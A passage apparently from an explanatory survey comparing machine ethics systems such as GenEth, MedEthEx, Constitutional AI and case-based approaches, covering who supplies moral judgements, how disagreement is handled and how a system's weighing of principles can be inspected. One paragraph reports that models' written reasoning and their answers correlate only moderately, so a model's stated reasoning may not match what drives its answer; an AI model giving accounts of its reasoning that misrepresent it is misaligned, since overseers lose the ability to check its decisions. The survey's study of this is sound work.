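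Caputo draws on the American legal scholars Ronald Dworkin and Cass Sunstein. Dworkin thought judges should decide hard cases by the moral principles that best fit and justify earlier decisions. Sunstein stressed that people can agree on an outcome without agreeing on the reason for it, which he called an incompletely theorized agreement. Toulmin had reported this kind of agreement in the US commission on human research. Caputo wants models to learn from both principles and cases, using the principles to identify what cases have in common and the cases to work out what the principles mean.

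He therefore objects to letting experts choose the dimensions in *Case Repositories*, because their choice shuts out anything that only other people would have noticed. In his version, members of the public would first choose principles such as fairness. A language model would generate examples of each principle at work, and the participants would decide whether each example really was fair and explain why. Where people who had started from different principles picked the same answer, the model could treat that answer as settled. (Caputo began working with the Washington team after he wrote the article.)

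This would give more people a say, but it could miss considerations that experts would raise. The lawyers knew that the game company's duties depend on whether children play, and the public might not have thought of it. The language model that generates the examples also affects which cases people judge. If it never produces a case about a sedated patient, nobody will be asked about one. Experts could help by looking for missing cases, even if they had no special authority over the answers.

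### How these systems differ from GenEth

| System | Who supplies the judgements | What a person can inspect |
|---|---|---|
| GenEth | ethicists | the learned clauses and the cases behind them |
| Constitutional AI | the developer writes principles, and a model applies them | the principles, but not how the model balances them |
| *Case Repositories* | experts choose what to vary, and the public rates the replies | the cases and their ratings |
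| *Case Law Grounding* | a community, through its past decisions | which precedents decided the case |
| ProEthica | a professional board, with corrections by the user | the extracted obligations, conflicts and precedents |

*Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* points out that MedEthEx needs one definitive answer for each training case, so it can't learn from two trainers who disagree. MedEthEx approximates the advice of the ethicist who trained it. GenEth has the same limitation. A repository of public ratings can record that people were divided, and a cautious model could tell the user about the disagreement. Chen and Zhang's program loses that information when it takes the most common decision.

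GenEth's weighing of duties is still the easiest to check, because anyone who reads its clauses can find the one that would steer a car into a pedestrian. With a language model, a critic has to infer the weighing from its verdicts. A researcher could start with MedEthEx's eighteen cases, write each as a story about a patient, ask the model what the health worker should do, repeat the question with the facts in a different order, and see whether any one principle fits all the answers. Reading the model's own account of its reasoning is quicker but less reliable. Chiu and colleagues scored both the reasoning that models wrote before answering and the answers themselves. Even after an adjustment for length, the two scores were only moderately correlated across models (0.47), and the correlation wasn't statistically significant.

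The systems also behave differently in unforeseen cases. If no ethicist had entered sedation as a feature, GenEth would give the patient whose calm refusal is due to a sedative the same grades as one who is calm because she has made up her mind, and would leave both alone. A language model that read the sedated patient's notes would probably mention the sedative. Its recommendation would then depend on a weighing that nobody has written down, so the hospital would have to ask the model to find out what it would recommend.

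Chen and Zhang's program would retrieve the 15 most similar refusals, and a careful nurse might reject all of them because none of those patients had been sedated. The program treats an empty list of precedents as a tie between all 15 and breaks the tie by choosing the closest case, so it would follow a precedent that the nurse had just rejected. That matters little when the question is whether to delete a comment about a video game, but a hospital would want the program to stop and ask the nurse what to do.
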